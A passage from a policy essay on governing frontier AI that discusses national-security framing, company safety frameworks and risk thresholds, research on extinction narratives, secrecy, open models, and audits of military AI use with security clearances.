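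The same month, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. National security arguments had helped to create AI rules, and now they were also used to oppose them. Treating AI as a security matter therefore doesn't settle what a government will do about it, since an official who fears engineered plagues wants more oversight and one who fears China may want less.

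Other governments still use computing thresholds. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. The gap that Khlaaf and colleagues described also remains, because the European law doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and California can't tell the Pentagon how to use the AI it buys.

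### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West take their view of who should decide how much danger is tolerable from Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer whose methods they accuse the AI companies of abandoning. Starr separated measuring a risk from accepting it. An expert can estimate how often a reactor will fail and how many people it will kill, but whether the electricity is worth those deaths depends on what people value. Starr therefore thought that in a democracy the expert's job ends with the estimate, and he regarded experts making the decision as a sign of autocracy.

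The estimate can't settle the matter. Suppose one plant kills one person every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Both plants have an expected toll of one death a year. Some people will think the rare disaster is worse because it could wipe out a town, and others will think the steady toll is worse because it falls on the same few workers. Starr associated decisions based only on expected harm with autocratic governments.

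Starr did propose a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year for every million members of the public, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent within a decade. Spread evenly, that is about 1 per cent a year, or an expected 10,000 deaths a year for every million people. By that estimate, the risk from AI is about 100 times Starr's limit. Hubinger's figure is a judgement, not a measurement, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI is too dangerous. But if he is even roughly right, a few companies are imposing a risk that no public body has agreed to.

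Starr's work supports critics of the industry less than it first appears to. He inferred what the public would accept from statistics about risks people had already put up with, rather than by asking them. He concluded that people tolerate risks they choose, such as skiing, at about a thousand times the level of risks that others impose on them. American nuclear regulation wasn't a model of democratic deliberation either. Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, and its successor didn't adopt numerical safety goals until 1986.

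AI companies mostly set their own safety limits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8.

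The companies did especially badly on deciding how much risk to accept, a decision that Starr gave to the public. None described how it had made that decision, and almost none mentioned seeking outside guidance. xAI's limit for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept. OpenAI's definition would fit a policy that tolerates a one-in-ten chance of severe harm as well as one that tolerates a one-in-a-million chance, although the first is 100,000 times more permissive.

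Some policies also tied the limit to what competitors did. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the version Stelling and colleagues graded, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous ability without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind could likewise justify a release by comparing the added risk with its rivals' models. Standards can fall without anyone intending it if every company measures itself against the least careful one.

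The grades assess what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. Stelling's team did the work at SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write the policy that came third. Anthropic has since replaced its own policy. The team held a young industry to standards that older industries took decades to develop. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the low marks.

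Governments have begun to build these private policies into law. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes. A developer can also avoid violations by writing a framework that promises very little.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make people worry less about the harm AI does now. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

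One group in each experiment read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in subject but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

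People who saw the headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, and about equally serious if they happened.

In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered people's rating of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The drop was most likely due to chance, but a small effect remains possible. Reading five headlines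 in one sitting is also very different from seeing years of news coverage.

The more serious limitation is that public attention and policy attention work differently. Someone answering a survey can worry more about everything at once, but a legislature has a fixed number of days and a regulator has a fixed budget. A hearing on engineered plagues uses time that members could have spent on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

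Talk of extinction has reached the people who set such agendas. *Big bang, low bar* notes that it came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British summit of November 2023. That doesn't show whether it drew attention away from other harms. A fair test would compare the hearings, staff and money devoted to each kind of harm before and after this talk spread, and allow for the possibility that alarm increases attention to AI as a whole.

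Britain provides an apparent example of displacement. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Fear of catastrophe may not have been the main cause, since Vance had attacked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris that same week. British regulators of data protection and equality also kept their powers. Still, a public body set aside one kind of harm to work on another, a change that a survey of voters could not have detected.

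### Secrecy and the developer's word

Companies hide the details of their models from competitors, and governments hide military uses from enemies. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that the two kinds of secrecy reinforce each other, so outsiders cannot examine the product or its use. The government cited both kinds when it blacked out parts of the Pentagon's AI contracts.

Officials with access to classified work still depend on developers for information about risks. The Pentagon, for example, asked the companies to forecast the risks of their own future products. Outside researchers found the weaknesses in Fable's safeguards because they could use the model, which they couldn't have done if it had been classified.

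Employees who leave are another source of independent information. OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Swoboda and colleagues think these agreements suggest that the company wanted to restrict discussion of all harms, which counts against the theory that it was using warnings of extinction to distract from other harms. A state project would restrict staff much more, because people who reveal classified information can go to prison. Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and publish his fears the same day, but an engineer on the kind of government project that Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed would need permission to do so.

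Secrecy can also increase the danger. An agency that learns of a software flaw can have it fixed or keep it for spying. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, along with a tool to exploit it. Hackers obtained the tool and published it in 2017, and the NotPetya attackers then used it. Models like Mythos find many flaws, so agencies with access to these models will face that choice much more often.

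### Small developers and open models

A computing threshold places little burden on small companies, because few can afford such a large training run. California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Limits on weights burden companies that publish their models much more. Once anyone can download and alter a model, the developer can't monitor its users, add a filter or withdraw the model. A rule requiring any of these would in effect ban open release.

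Security clearances also favour large companies. A start-up might run out of money during the 18 months of vetting that Anthropic went through, and an open project with volunteers in several countries could hardly qualify.

Supporters of limits on sharing model weights can answer that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. Anthropic had a commercial reason to warn the White House about DeepSeek's R1, but the general point about recall is true regardless of who makes it.

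American rules would not bind most of the companies that matter. Stelling and colleagues list six developers, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety policies and hadn't done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba made no such promise. Most of these companies publish open models. Hugging Face has already relied on a Chinese model for its defence, and stricter American rules would make reliance on Chinese models more common.

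On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers had the best score, so small companies aren't necessarily careless. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn, or that ambitious promises may be easier to write when nobody expects your models to be dangerous enough to test those promises.

### Combining audit with secrecy

Defenders of treating AI as a security matter can fairly answer the complaint about dependence by pointing out that only security agencies can check some claims. Most employees of AI companies may not lawfully see classified details of nuclear weapons, so they can't tell whether a model's answers about them are right. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's warheads, can tell, and it began testing Claude for such knowledge in 2024. Intelligence agencies also know what attackers are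 trying to do and where they get stuck. Publishing a complete test of a model could show attackers which questions to ask.

Security agencies are also customers, so their officials can have a reason to overlook a model's faults if they want to use it, or to find faults if they are in a contract dispute with its developer. Some American intelligence officials wanted to use AI to find weaknesses in networks, according to the anonymous source who described their reaction to Mythos. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is now designing the system through which developers will report incidents.

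Britain's AISI is a better arrangement. It belongs to a civilian department, it tested Mythos with the developer's cooperation, and it published how many of the 32 steps in its simulated attack the model completed, but not instructions for carrying them out. An audit of secret military uses could follow the same pattern. Auditors with clearances would see the model, the test and how the armed forces use the system. They would answer to a legislature rather than the agency that buys the model, and would publish their scope, findings and any disagreement, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. The developer could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions.

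Existing commitments fall short on that last condition. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. xAI committed in February 2025 to outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give vetted experts or government agencies unredacted versions of what it publishes.

Giving overseers security clearances isn't enough by itself, as American phone surveillance shows. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' calls in bulk. A secret court approved the programme from 2006, and the agency briefed congressional committees, but the public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents. Officials said the agency's surveillance programmes had helped stop dozens of attacks. A government privacy board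 with access to the classified files examined the claim and reported in January 2014 that it could find no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The judges and legislators were also cleared to see secrets, but the board published its findings, and Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.
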